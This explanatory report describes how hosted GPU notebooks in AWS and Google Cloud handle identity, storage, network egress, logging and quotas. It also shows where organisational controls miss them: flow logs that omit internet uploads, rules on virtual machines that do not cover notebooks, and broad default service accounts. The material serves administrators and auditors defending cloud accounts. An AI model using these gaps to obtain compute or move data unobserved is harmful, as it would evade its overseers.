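# Hosted notebooks as GPU computers with internet access

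## What a hosted notebook is

A computational notebook is a document that combines code, text explaining the code, and the code's results, such as tables and charts. Anyone who opens it can change the code and run it again in place. Most notebooks use Jupyter, an open-source program that displays the document in a web browser. Jupyter and Google's Colab have become the default way to program with data in almost every branch of science and engineering, according to *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on sharing GPUs among notebook users.

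A hosted notebook runs code on a cloud provider's machine instead of the user's own computer. The provider sets up and manages the machine, so the user needs only a browser and an account. The machine may have several GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, and it usually has internet access.

### From a cell to the GPU and back

The basic unit of a notebook is the cell, a box that holds either text or some lines of code. Suppose a researcher types a few lines that load a language model and prompt it for a paragraph, then presses "run". The browser sends those lines over a web connection to the notebook server, a program on the hosted machine that also saves the document, lists files and offers a command-line terminal. The server passes the code to the kernel, a separate process that runs code in one programming language, typically Python.

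The kernel runs the lines in order. To load the model, it reads the weights (the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up a trained model) from disk and copies them into the GPU's own memory. The GPU does the arithmetic and returns the result to the kernel. The kernel then sends the text through the server to the browser, which displays it under the cell.

*Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (Milligan, 2018), an account of notebooks at a university supercomputing centre, explains that a crash in the user's code does not stop the server, because the kernel is a separate process. This separation also means that the kernel does not depend on the browser, so a researcher can close the laptop while a calculation continues.

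When the cell finishes, the kernel keeps running and holds the variables, imported libraries and loaded model in memory for the next cell to use. Restarting the kernel clears them from memory, so anything not saved to disk is lost. Loading a large model can take many minutes and preparing a dataset can take hours, so people are reluctant to shut anything down. A session, the period from the start of the notebook's machine or container to its shutdown, therefore tends to last far longer than its code takes to run.

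Carver and colleagues report that providers also typically reserve the GPU for the whole session, even though it sits idle for much of that time. They built an alternative that attaches a GPU only while a cell is running and copies the large objects in GPU memory to shared storage. To be fast enough for interactive work, it has to keep three synchronised copies of each kernel on different servers, which may help explain why most services simply reserve the GPU.

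### The main services in 2026

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells two relevant services. SageMaker Studio is a web workspace in which a user opens JupyterLab (Jupyter's newer interface), a code editor or RStudio. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio*, AWS gave the Studio name to a new product in November 2023 and renamed the previous one Studio Classic, so older descriptions of Studio can be misleading. SageMaker notebook instances are older and simpler. Each is one rented machine that runs a Jupyter server.

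SageMaker notebook instances are an older product, but some are large machines. In May 2026 AWS began offering instances in its Northern Virginia region with eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and 1,440 GB of GPU memory in total, and *Announcing Region Expansion of P6-B200 instances on SageMaker Notebook Instances* (2026) recommends these machines for developing and fine-tuning large language models. A month later AWS added a cheaper class of machine with up to eight L40S GPUs of 48 GB each, which *SageMaker Notebook Instances now support G6e instance types* (2026) describes as suitable for running language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

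Google's nearest equivalent is Vertex AI Workbench, which gives the user a virtual machine with JupyterLab and common machine-learning libraries already installed. Google rebranded Vertex AI as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at its 2026 Cloud Next conference, as THE Journal's *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reported, so the current documentation uses the name Agent Platform Workbench. Colab Enterprise requires less knowledge of the infrastructure. It creates a virtual machine, which Google calls a runtime, when a user first runs a cell, so the user can run code "without needing to understand runtimes", according to Google Cloud's *Runtimes and runtime templates*.

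Colab Enterprise works inside a customer's cloud project, where the organisation's administrators can choose the network and machine type and decide who may use them. It is separate from the consumer Colab, which anyone with a personal Google account can open and which normally runs code on machines outside any customer's cloud project.

Both Amazon products, SageMaker Studio and SageMaker notebook instances, appear to be open to new customers. AWS uses the word "maintenance" for services that it keeps running for existing customers but closes to new ones. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) reproduces the maintenance list as of 3 July. The list includes SageMaker Studio Lab, which is a separate product, but neither Studio nor notebook instances. Both are also absent from AWS's *Services in Sunset*, a list of services with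 a fixed end date that includes announcements up to 29 September 2026. In July, AWS did retire an old operating system, Amazon Linux 2, and customers can no longer create or restart notebook instances that use it.

The evidence for Google is less direct. Google Cloud (2026) released a fix for Workbench on 8 September, and its introductory pages for Workbench and Colab Enterprise contain instructions for creating new machines and no notice of closure.

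### Five parts behind one web page

Each of these services combines a machine, an attached identity, a disk, a network route and a web login. A customer could assemble the same parts from the provider's other products. The notebook service saves that work, but it also makes the parts easy to overlook.

The machine is a virtual machine (a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer) or a container (an isolated package of software that runs on one). A cell isn't limited to data analysis. Python can start any other program on the machine, so a cell can compile software, run a web server or mine cryptocurrency. Milligan describes the Jupyter server as a browser interface that can reach arbitrary files and run arbitrary code. He concludes that it should run only with permissions the user already has, so the operating system or the container has to set the limits.

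The attached identity lets code in a cell act on cloud resources outside the machine. Every cloud provider has a control plane, the interface through which customers create, change and delete resources. Each control-plane request, such as launching a machine, altering a firewall rule or deleting a database, must come from an identity with permission to make it. Code in a notebook usually gets such an identity without a password. On many cloud machines, it requests temporary credentials from the metadata service, an address that normally only software inside the machine can reach, and uses them to sign its control-plane requests.

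SageMaker notebook instances come with Amazon's command-line tool and its Python library for cloud requests, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker notebook instances*. One line in a cell can therefore list an organisation's stored files or start a training job on other machines, if the notebook's identity has permission. The broader those permissions are, the less the size of the notebook's own machine limits what it can do. Colab Enterprise can run a notebook with the credentials of whoever runs it, in which case the code can do whatever that person can do. The standard safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. A notebook that analyses one dataset would get an identity that can read that dataset and nothing else.

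The disk keeps work between sessions. AWS's *JupyterLab administrator guide* describes a JupyterLab workspace in Studio as a storage volume, a machine and a software image, with the code and environment variables stored on the volume. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, so the disk may hold these as well as research data when a later session starts. Code run in a cell can also save files there, such as downloaded model weights or a program to run in a later session. How much is kept depends on the product. Maintenance updates on the older notebook instances can erase everything outside one folder, and Colab Enterprise deletes a runtime's disks along with the runtime.

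The network route determines where the code can send and fetch data. A provider connects the machine either to a network the provider manages or to the customer's virtual private cloud (VPC), the customer's own network inside the provider's cloud. Researchers rely on egress, the traffic that leaves the notebook for other networks, to install software packages and download datasets or open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The same route can carry files out. A program inside the notebook can also open an outward connection and keep it open, which lets commands and data pass in both directions even though an outsider generally cannot connect to the notebook's machine from the internet.

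The web login controls who may send code to the kernel. Jupyter's designers originally assumed a user sitting at the same computer, so the server accepted connections only from that machine and checked a secret token. Hosted services instead have users sign in through the provider's own account system. An organisation can add conditions, such as which device or location a person signs in from. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Agent Platform Workbench* explains that Workbench checks these conditions when the user signs in, and afterwards only if the browser's login cookie has expired. Between those checks, the kernel keeps running any code it has already received.

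### Three ways to get a GPU

A researcher can also rent a GPU without a notebook, either by launching a virtual machine directly or by submitting a batch job, which is a finished program that a scheduler runs when hardware is free. All three options can provide the same model of GPU.

In an ordinary cloud account, the control plane can approve each of these requests automatically. It checks whether the identity has permission and whether the request fits within the account's quota, which is the provider's limit on how much of a resource the account may use at once. People are involved earlier, when an administrator grants the permission and the provider agrees to raise the quota. GPU quotas often start at or near zero, so a request for an increase may be the only time anyone outside the research team asks what the GPUs are for.

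| | Virtual machine | Batch job | Hosted notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user submits | A request for a machine; the software comes later | A finished script and a request for hardware | A request for a session; the code comes one cell at a time |
| Who or what approves it | Permissions and quota | Permissions, quota and a scheduler; in some organisations, a colleague who reviews the script | An administrator, who sets up the workspace once; then permissions and quota |
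| What normally ends it | Someone stops the machine | The script finishes | The user or an idle timer stops the session |
| What record remains | A control-plane entry for the machine | A job identifier, the script, the hardware, the running time and the output | A control-plane entry for the session, and the notebook file if the user keeps it |

The batch job leaves the most complete record, because its code has to exist before the run begins. Someone can read the code first and later compare it with the output. A batch job can still do harm, since its script can download and run something else once it starts, and a reviewer may approve it without checking it closely. But a scheduler gives the job a lasting identifier, which staff can use to find the machine it is running on or to stop it.

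A notebook file is a poor record of the user's work, even though it shows code and results side by side. If the user runs a cell, rewrites it and runs it again, the file keeps only the last version. If the user deletes the cell, the variables it created remain in the kernel's memory. Commands run in the terminal are not saved in the file. A list of virtual machines is also a poor record of the work done on them, but fewer people would mistake it for a good one.

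The routes also overlap more than the table shows. The Minnesota Supercomputing Institute wanted to offer notebooks on a cluster whose users normally submitted scripts and waited, so its staff wrote software that starts each notebook server as a batch job. Milligan reports that users chose from four preset kinds of job, such as one with more memory or one with a longer running time. The scheduler could then count and stop notebooks like any other job. However, the submitted job was only the notebook server and did not include what the user later typed into it.

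Google's Workbench can run a notebook file once or on a schedule, with hardware chosen for that run, even while the user's own notebook machine is off. It stores the executed copy for others to inspect. This suits finished code, but waiting for a scheduler is tiresome during trial and error. Carver and colleagues note that services which connect the notebook page to a batch queue add delays for starting containers and waiting in line.

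With the right permissions, a user can also take the other two routes from a notebook, by running a cell that submits batch jobs or launches virtual machines. These keep running after the notebook has closed. To know how much computing power a notebook user commands, an administrator has to check the identity's permissions and the account's quotas as well as the GPU in the notebook's machine.

It is hard for the people who run or secure a hosted notebook service to decide when a session is a research tool and when it is general-purpose computing that other controls miss. An organisation may review the scripts that go to its GPU cluster, require approval before a team puts a model into service, and keep an inventory of its virtual machines. A notebook can bypass the script review because no finished script exists, and the approval step because nobody has declared a service. It may also be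 hard to fit into the inventory. Workbench, for example, runs on an ordinary Google virtual machine, but customers cannot edit that machine through the usual virtual-machine interface and must use a separate one for notebooks.

Two sessions could start on identical eight-GPU machines. In one, a researcher adjusts a model on a public dataset, using an identity that can read only one storage folder. In the other, the code downloads a model, runs it around the clock for someone outside the organisation, and uses an administrator's identity to start more machines. Both sessions begin with a routine request for a notebook, and the logged requests might differ little except in the name of the identity.

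## Identity, storage and network in the providers' documentation

Most of the difference between two such sessions comes from options that an administrator sets, or leaves alone, before anyone opens a notebook. AWS and Google publish these options and their defaults, so readers can work out what a notebook can do by default. Much depends on whose account or project the machine is in. A SageMaker notebook runs on a machine in an AWS-owned account. Workbench creates its machine in the customer's own project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources, permissions and bills, and Colab Enterprise appears to do the same.

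### Starting a session in SageMaker Studio

An organisation using Studio first creates a domain, which holds its users and their storage and network settings. Each user has a profile with an execution role, the AWS identity that gives a notebook its cloud permissions. A user who signs in through an AWS account needs the CreatePresignedDomainUrl permission to generate a sign-in link. Starting a machine for JupyterLab requires the CreateApp permission.

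The execution role needs permission to call CreateApp. According to AWS's *Connect Amazon SageMaker Studio in a VPC to External Resources*, the Studio page in the browser sends its requests to AWS with temporary credentials from the user's execution role. Code in a notebook cell uses the same role, so if the role allows a researcher to start a machine from the page, it will usually allow the researcher's code to start more, up to the account's quota.

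AWS rents out ordinary virtual machines through EC2. A Studio machine doesn't appear in the customer's list of EC2 machines or count against their EC2 quota. SageMaker has its own quotas, which limit the number of running Studio applications by machine type. An account could therefore have an EC2 quota of zero for eight-GPU machines and still be able to start one in Studio, or the other way round.

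The execution role determines how much the code can do elsewhere in the account. AWS's quick set-up creates a role with a ready-made policy called AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. This policy permits most SageMaker actions, including starting training jobs on other machines, and gives access to files in any storage bucket with "sagemaker" in its name. An administrator can instead write a much narrower role that grants only the permissions the researcher needs, but has to know in advance what those are.

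Studio keeps files on the JupyterLab workspace's storage volume, which remains until someone deletes the workspace. It also keeps files on the domain's shared file system, which has a folder for each user and runs on Amazon EFS, a network storage service. Stopping the machine generally removes software that the user installed anywhere else.

A Studio session has no fixed time limit. An administrator can turn on idle shutdown, which is off by default, and set the inactivity period to between an hour and a year. The user's web login expires after 12 hours at most, which closes the page but does not stop the machine.

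The available machines have one to eight GPUs, depending on the region. The large Blackwell machines that AWS announced in May 2026 were for the older notebook instances, so Studio may not offer them.

### Where SageMaker's internet traffic goes

By default, a Studio domain uses two networks. One is an AWS-managed VPC that provides direct internet access, according to AWS's *Use Amazon SageMaker geospatial capabilities in Your Amazon Virtual Private Cloud*. The other, which the customer chooses, carries encrypted traffic between the domain and the EFS file system.

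In the default mode, when a notebook cell downloads a model from a public website, the request leaves through a network interface in the AWS-managed VPC and passes through an internet gateway there. The request reaches the website from an IP address that belongs to AWS's SageMaker account, according to an answer in the AWS forum thread *how to allowlist sagemaker ip*. Requests to Amazon's file storage, its monitoring service and SageMaker itself take the same route. But if the cell saves the model to the EFS file system, that copy travels through the customer's VPC.

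The file connection doesn't let the notebook's code reach other machines in the customer's network. In another forum thread, *connect to rds from basic sagemaker studio domain*, a user asked about connecting to a company database from a default Studio notebook. The reply was that this would work only if the database was open to the internet. An organisation with data on private servers therefore has a practical reason to leave the default mode, apart from security.

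The alternative is VPC-only mode, in which all of the notebook's traffic goes through the customer's VPC. An administrator can choose it when creating the domain or switch to it later. For this mode, AWS requires private subnets, which are sections of the network with no direct internet connection.

A private subnet can still have an indirect connection. The usual way to add one is a NAT gateway, a device that forwards outgoing connections from private machines and returns the replies. If the customer has one, the download works as follows:

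1. The request leaves the notebook through a network interface in the customer's private subnet.
2. The security group, a set of firewall rules on that interface, allows the outgoing connection.
3. The subnet's routing table sends the request to the NAT gateway.
4. The NAT gateway replaces the notebook's private address with its own public address and passes the request through the customer's internet gateway.
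5. The website replies to the NAT gateway, which returns the data to the notebook.

A Studio domain in VPC-only mode can therefore still have internet access. AWS recommends a NAT gateway for Studio users who need it, and warns that connecting the domain to a public subnet won't work. An auditor who finds "VpcOnly" in a domain's settings knows whose network carries the traffic, but still has to check the routing table and firewall rules to see whether the domain can reach the internet.

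To cut Studio off from the internet, the customer leaves out the NAT gateway and any other outward route. Studio then needs private connections, which AWS calls VPC endpoints, to the AWS services it depends on. AWS lists endpoints for SageMaker, Studio and file storage, and two more for researchers who start training jobs from a notebook. AWS's *Set up Studio to run with subnets without internet access* describes this as an isolated network environment.

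Two indirect routes may remain. By default, the file-storage endpoint doesn't limit which buckets the notebook can reach, so code with credentials for an outsider's bucket could copy files there. SageMaker's training containers also have internet access by default. A notebook without internet access could therefore start a training job that has it, if the execution role permits this and no policy forces the job onto the customer's network.

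#### What the customer's network logs record

AWS customers can record network traffic with VPC flow logs, which an administrator has to switch on. The logs list the addresses and ports at each end of a connection, the amount of data, and whether the firewall allowed the traffic, but not the data itself.

Flow logs cover only network interfaces in the customer's own VPC. In Studio's default mode, they can record traffic to the EFS file system but none of the notebook's internet traffic, not even a 100 GB upload to a public website. AWS still logs control-plane requests separately, but that log wouldn't include the upload.

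In VPC-only mode, flow logs can record the notebook's connections to internal servers, to AWS endpoints and, through a NAT gateway, to the internet. The entry for the notebook's own interface shows its private address and the outside destination, which helps an investigator connect the traffic to a particular session. Flow logs leave out some traffic, including lookups that go to Amazon's own DNS servers and requests to the metadata service.

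VPC-only mode also has drawbacks, because it puts the notebook on the same network as the customer's other systems. AWS warns that loose incoming firewall rules could let anyone with access to the VPC use another person's Studio applications without logging in. It recommends a separate security group for each user. The customer must also plan the network before users arrive and reserve enough addresses. AWS's *Network management* gives an example in which 100 people working at once need 511 addresses.

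If a customer connects one of SageMaker's older notebook instances to a VPC but leaves direct internet access on, the instance sends traffic for addresses inside the VPC through the customer's network and nearly all other traffic through AWS's network, according to AWS's *Connect a Notebook Instance in a VPC to External Resources*. Unlike a default Studio notebook, the instance can reach both an internal database and the public internet. The customer's flow logs would record the database connection but not a later upload of the results to the internet.

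Both SageMaker products allow direct internet access by default. AWS's *Connect to Amazon SageMaker AI resources from within a VPC* explains that this lets customers download popular packages and notebooks, but warns that malicious code in a public notebook or library could access their data.

### Vertex AI Workbench

According to Google Cloud's instructions, a user needs the Notebooks Admin role on the project to create a Workbench notebook, or the Notebooks Runner role if the notebook will use its owner's personal credentials. Neither set of instructions lists the standard role for launching virtual machines.

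The machine is still a virtual machine on Compute Engine, Google's counterpart to EC2. A Google-managed identity called the Notebooks Service Account creates it for the user, as Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting Agent Platform Workbench* shows in its advice on a failed launch. The machine is in the customer's project and uses that project's Compute Engine quota, including its GPU quota.

The creator chooses the type and number of GPUs from those available in a particular zone. Google Cloud's *Change machine type and configure GPUs of an Agent Platform Workbench instance* gives steps for changing both on an existing notebook, so an administrator who approved a small machine may later find a large one under the same name, though the quota still limits its size.

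Workbench keeps the machine's disks when the user shuts it down, and some charges continue. Files, installed software and saved credentials remain until someone removes them or deletes the machine. Google sets no maximum session length. Idle shutdown is on by default, and the creator can set it to between 10 minutes and 24 hours or turn it off.

#### The default service account

Workbench controls who can open a notebook separately from which identity its code uses. In single-user mode, only one named person can open JupyterLab. In service-account mode, anyone with permission to act as a particular service account, which is a cloud identity for software instead of a person, can open it. In both modes, the code normally uses a service account. According to Google Cloud's *Manage access to an instance's JupyterLab interface*, the creator can't change the mode later. If several people share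 a notebook in service-account mode, a log that names only the service account won't identify which of them ran the code.

The creator can specify a custom service account or use the Compute Engine default service account, which all of a project's virtual machines can share. *Ensure That Instances Are Not Configured To Use the Default Service Account*, the security company Tenable's copy of a widely used configuration benchmark, warns that Google automatically gives the default account the project's Editor role, which allows reading and writing in most Google Cloud services.

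A researcher with no personal permission to launch virtual machines could then launch one from a cell, because Google checks the service account's permissions. Code in the notebook could also read or delete data unrelated to the research.

Not every default account has the Editor role. An administrator can remove it, or block the automatic grant with an organisation policy, a rule that applies across a customer's projects. According to Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints*, some of these policies apply even if the customer never set them. Google has enforced a policy against the automatic grant for new organisations since May 2024. Default accounts in older organisations may still have the broad Editor role, so knowing that a notebook uses a "default service account" isn't enough to tell what it can do.

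#### End-user credentials in Workbench

A Workbench notebook can use its owner's credentials instead. The creator selects single-user mode and enables the option, and the owner consents the first time they open JupyterLab. From then on, code in the notebook can do what the owner can do in Google Cloud. The machine keeps a Google-managed service account with limited permissions for tasks such as exporting logs.

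User credential access avoids the broad default account, and two researchers with different permissions no longer get the same access. But a senior engineer's notebook may have more access than before. Google Cloud's *Create an instance with user credential access* also lists a weakness in oversight. The user consents to an OAuth client, a registered application that receives access on the user's behalf. Google runs one such client for all customers, and an organisation can't set detailed controls on it or log its use.

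Even a notebook whose service account has limited permissions may end up with its user's credentials. The same instructions describe signing in from the JupyterLab terminal by running a command and pasting in a verification code. The command stores the credentials on the machine, where they may remain after the session ends. An administrator who checks only the service account would miss these credentials.

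#### Internet access in Workbench

A new Workbench machine gets an external IP address by default, so it can reach the internet from the customer's own VPC. Unlike in Studio's default mode, the customer's network logs can cover this traffic if an administrator has enabled them.

The creator can leave out the external address, but the notebook may still have internet access, as with VPC-only Studio. Google Cloud's tutorial *Create a secure Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Workbench instance* builds a machine without an external address, then gives it outgoing internet access through Cloud NAT so that users can install software.

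Without either route, ordinary work becomes difficult. In *unable to create instance or install libraries*, a post on Google's developer forum, Rajavelu described a Workbench notebook that an organisation policy barred from having an external address. The notebook could be created only without the address, and the user then could not install any libraries.

### Colab Enterprise and its runtime templates

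A Colab Enterprise user needs only the Colab Enterprise User role to create a notebook and run it on a default runtime. The standard default runtime has no GPU, but the user can switch to a default runtime that has one. Google Cloud gives both versions a 100 GiB boot disk, the project's default network, public internet access and end-user credentials.

A runtime template is a saved set of choices for creating runtimes. Making one requires the Colab Enterprise Admin role. The administrator chooses the machine, the number and type of GPUs, the size of the data disk, the network and the idle period, and can add a script that runs after the machine starts. Two checkboxes, both selected by default, control public internet access and end-user credentials, according to Google Cloud's *Create a runtime template*.

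Anyone who uses a custom template needs access to it as well as permission to create runtimes. A template's restrictions apply only to runtimes created from it. If an organisation creates a template with no internet access, its researchers could still press "run" and get the default runtime unless a separate policy prevents this.

Turning off public internet access in a template turns it off for every runtime that uses the template. A NAT gateway can restore access to a Workbench machine that has no external address, so an administrator should test a connection from inside the runtime before treating it as offline.

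#### Acting as the user

Colab Enterprise uses end-user credentials by default, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Colab Enterprise*, while Workbench offers them as an option. With these credentials, code in a notebook cell can delete a database or start a large virtual machine if the user has permission to do so.

A colleague who opens a shared notebook runs it on a separate machine, with their own credentials and permissions rather than the author's. A cell that fails for a student because of missing permissions might work for the head of the laboratory, so it is risky to run a shared notebook without reading it first. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* likewise separates permission to open or edit a notebook from the access its code has to other services.

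An administrator can turn off end-user credentials, which removes automatic access. A user can still sign in through the notebook's code, so the runtime may still hold that person's credentials.

The virtual machine also has its own identity. In a 2024 version of Google's *Vertex AI API . projects . locations . notebookRuntimes*, turning on end-user credentials switched the machine from the default Compute Engine service account to a Google-managed one. The current reference, Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, marks the old service-account field as deprecated and gives a Google-managed service account as the runtime's identity. Advice on Colab Enterprise that warns about the default Compute Engine account may therefore be out of date.

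#### How long a runtime lasts

Google deletes a default runtime and the files on it 18 hours after creation, according to Google Cloud's description of the runtime, but a field further down the same reference gives 24 hours. For planning a calculation of about that length, 18 hours is the safer assumption.

A runtime from a custom template lasts six months from its creation or latest upgrade. Google then stops it, but the user can upgrade it for another six months. Like a stopped Workbench instance, a stopped runtime keeps its disks, and the customer still pays for them. An organisation that relies on the 18-hour deletion to remove forgotten programs needs to know who can create custom runtimes.

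Both kinds shut down after 180 minutes of inactivity by default, but a template can change or remove this limit. A runtime counts as inactive only when its kernel isn't running code and no notebook is connected to it, according to a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Idle shutdown*. A cell that runs continuously would therefore prevent the shutdown, but the deletion deadline would still apply to a default runtime.

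#### GPUs and quota

A template can use any available machine type, and the available GPUs vary by region. The project's Compute Engine quotas limit a runtime's virtual machine, disks, processors and GPUs, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits*. One project's use doesn't reduce another's quota.

That quota can block a request for even one GPU, as a user reported in *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum. The user wanted the GPU in Colab Enterprise to fine-tune a Korean text-to-speech model, but the runtime failed because the project's worldwide GPU quota was zero. Google's system automatically rejected a request to raise it. This is only one person's account, but it shows that the project's ordinary GPU quota applies to a Colab Enterprise notebook. A similar EC2 quota would not have stopped a SageMaker notebook.

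### When a rule on virtual machines misses a notebook

An organisation might try to control its computing by restricting who can launch virtual machines. Whether such a control covers notebooks depends on the type of rule. A permission rule limits which identities can request a machine, so it could bar researchers from launching one. A machine rule restricts the machine itself, whoever requests it, for example by denying external IP addresses to every virtual machine in a project.

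In SageMaker Studio, neither kind of EC2 rule applies to the notebook's machine, because the user sends the request to SageMaker and the machine runs in AWS's account. A ban on launching eight-GPU machines in EC2 would not affect Studio, so the customer has to write a matching rule for SageMaker. The EC2 ban still applies if code in the notebook tries to launch an EC2 machine.

A researcher without permission to launch Compute Engine machines can still create a Workbench notebook if they have a suitable notebook role, because Google's service account launches the machine. But the machine belongs to the customer's project, and Compute Engine's policy on external addresses can block it, as happened to Rajavelu. Google Cloud reports the same error in its troubleshooting notes for RAD Lab, a toolkit for setting up research projects, where the policy stopped a notebook machine from launching.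 Both cases concern this one policy, so an administrator would need to test any others.

In Colab Enterprise, too, a Google-managed service account launches the machine, so a rule restricting the researcher's permissions may not block the launch. Rules on Compute Engine machines probably apply, since the runtime is one and uses the project's network and quota. The evidence is less direct than for Workbench, because none of the cases reported here shows a Compute Engine policy blocking a Colab Enterprise runtime. According to Google Cloud's *Create custom organization policy constraints*, Google's policy system also treats runtimes and their templates as separate resource types with their own rules.

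When notebook code launches another virtual machine on either provider, the usual permission rules apply to the identity the code uses. This is the researcher's own identity if the code runs with end-user credentials. If the code uses a service account or an execution role, the identity may have much wider permissions, and a rule that names only researchers would not apply to the request.

### The three services compared

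The table gives the position in October 2026, before a customer changes any options except where it mentions them.

| | SageMaker Studio | Vertex AI Workbench | Colab Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start a session | A sign-in permission, plus CreateApp on the execution role | Notebooks Admin, or Notebooks Runner with end-user credentials | Colab Enterprise User; the Admin role to create templates |
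| Where the machine runs | An account that AWS owns | The customer's project | Apparently the customer's project |
| Quota | SageMaker's own quotas | The project's Compute Engine quota | The project's Compute Engine quota |
| Identity that code uses | The user's execution role | A service account; the owner's credentials are optional | The credentials of whoever runs the notebook |
| Default internet route | A VPC that AWS manages | An external IP address on the customer's network | Public internet access from the project's default network |
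| Customer's network logs, if enabled | File-system traffic only; all VPC traffic in VPC-only mode, with a few exceptions | Can cover the machine's traffic | Probably can cover the machine's traffic |
| What remains after shutdown | The workspace volume and the shared file system | The machine's disks | The runtime's disks, until Google or the user deletes the runtime |
| Limit on a session | None; idle shutdown is off | None; idle shutdown is on | Deletion after 18 hours for a default runtime; six months between upgrades for a custom one; idle shutdown after 180 minutes |
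| GPUs | One to eight, depending on machine type and region | The types available in the chosen zone | None in the standard default runtime; a GPU default and custom templates are available |
| Does a ban on a researcher launching ordinary virtual machines also stop the notebook? | No | No, if the researcher has a notebook role | No, if the researcher has a Colab Enterprise role |

Customers can check their own settings fairly easily. One AWS command shows whether a Studio domain uses the default network mode, and a Google administrator can look up a runtime template in the web console. The documentation doesn't show how many customers leave internet access on, or how many Workbench notebooks still use a default service account with the Editor role. Those figures require measurements from real accounts.

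## How notebooks are used and why they are configured loosely

Adobe's research staff run notebooks on a cluster of GPU machines rented from AWS. Carver and colleagues, from Adobe and two American universities, analysed the cluster's logs from June to August 2021. Users choose how many GPUs a notebook needs before starting it, and the cluster reserves those GPUs until the notebook's container shuts down. The logs record how busy the reserved GPUs are every 15 seconds, so they show how long each task ran and how long the GPUs sat idle before and after it.

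### Short tasks and idle GPUs at Adobe

Half of the GPU tasks (single runs of a cell that uses a GPU) took two minutes or less, and three-quarters took five minutes or less. For comparison, the median task took about 10 minutes on a Microsoft cluster and 16 minutes on an Alibaba cluster, both of which mostly ran finished scripts through a scheduler.

Adobe's users also left more time between tasks, with a median of five minutes between submissions in the same session, compared with less than a minute on the other two clusters. Carver and colleagues attribute this to how people work in notebooks, where they change a few lines, run the cell, look at the result and change the code again.

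The reserved GPUs were idle over 81% of the time, and much of that idle time probably came from long stretches in which nobody ran anything on them. Pauses for editing can't easily explain all of it, because a session that ran a two-minute task every five minutes would keep its GPU busy 40% of the time, about twice the share in the logs. This comparison is rough because it relies on medians.

Nearly 70% of the GPUs sat idle for the entire session that reserved them. This figure counts GPUs rather than sessions, so a session that reserved eight GPUs and used one would add seven idle GPUs to the total. About three-quarters of sessions used their GPUs for at most 5% of the time, and 90% used them for less than a third of the time.

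These logs cover one company's research staff during one summer, before open-weight language models became widespread. Someone who keeps a large model loaded to test prompts may use a GPU quite differently. A shutdown rule like Colab Enterprise's default, which stops inactive machines after three hours, would also probably have ended many of the sessions in which the GPUs did nothing.

The Adobe logs are still useful to notebook service operators because they show that a long session with an idle GPU can be ordinary. A GPU in constant use would have been unusual there, so heavy GPU use can serve as a warning sign. But about one task in a hundred ran for more than three hours. If that share held across the full log of 545,467 tasks, over 5,000 of them were that long.

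### What people do in public notebooks

The Adobe figures measure how long the GPUs worked, but not how much of that work involved running or adapting an existing model. To study this, *LooseLeaf* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined published notebooks. It collected 5,004 from GitHub and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, by searching for terms such as "pytorch" (a machine-learning library), "llama" (a family of open-weight language models) and "lora" (a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute).

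About half of the notebooks trained a model. Another 20% fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task, and 20% ran a trained model to get its output, which is called inference. The remaining 8% did data analysis or something else.

The researchers used two language models to classify each cell by whether it needed a GPU. The models agreed on 94.5% of the cells, and the researchers counted a cell as needing a GPU if either model classified it that way. By this measure, 37% of the notebooks never needed a GPU, even though the researchers had found them by searching for GPU-related terms. In the remaining notebooks, the median share of cells that needed a GPU was 20%. The median GPU cell ran for about eight seconds, although some ran for hours.

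The search terms strongly affect these shares. A search for "llama" will find notebooks that run Llama models, so an administrator shouldn't expect 20% of an organisation's notebooks to be running inference. The search did find about 2,000 examples of fine-tuning or inference, which establishes that people commonly do this work in notebooks. The collection doesn't show how long the original sessions stayed open or how often people ran each cell before publishing.

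The eight-second median isn't comparable with Adobe's two minutes, because Adobe's logs have only one reading every 15 seconds, too few to measure very short tasks accurately. The LooseLeaf paper's figure for idle time, over 81% for reserved GPUs, comes from Carver and colleagues, three of whom also worked on LooseLeaf. The two papers therefore contain only one measurement of idle time, from one company.

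Wu and colleagues also examined a log of students who used a language model as a coding assistant for data analysis in notebooks. The median time between pasting the assistant's code into a cell and running it was 10.7 seconds. That is enough time to change a variable name, but probably not to check what a long block of code does with the notebook's files and permissions.

### How many organisations keep the loose settings

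Security companies have measured notebook settings by scanning their customers' cloud accounts. In Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025), a quarter of AWS users had set up SageMaker, and 91% of organisations with SageMaker had left root access on in at least one notebook instance. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* gives the figure as 90.5% and says the data is from December 2022 to November 2024.

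Users of SageMaker's older notebook instances have root access by default, which gives them full control of the machine's operating system. They can install system software, but they can also change system files or remove monitoring tools. According to the Tenable report, as quoted by AWSInsider, AWS recommends restricting root access.

Root access to the machine doesn't widen the notebook's cloud permissions, which come from its execution role. If that role can read only one storage bucket, a user with root access can still read only that bucket. Orca Security's *2024 State of AI Security Report* (2024), from another company that sells cloud security software, calls root the highest level of permissions in a cloud environment, which is misleading here. An AWS account's "root user" has that kind of power, but it is unrelated to root access to a notebook.

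According to Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* (2025), 77% of organisations using Google's Vertex AI Workbench had at least one notebook with the default Compute Engine service account. In older Google Cloud organisations, this account often has the Editor role.

#### Why "at least one" overstates typical practice

In both figures, Tenable counts an organisation if even one of its notebooks has the setting. Suppose that 20% of notebooks keep a default setting, independently of one another. The chance that none of an organisation's ten notebooks has it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Tenable would count the other 89% of organisations with ten notebooks, even though 80% of notebooks had the safer setting. If each organisation had five notebooks, it would count 67%.

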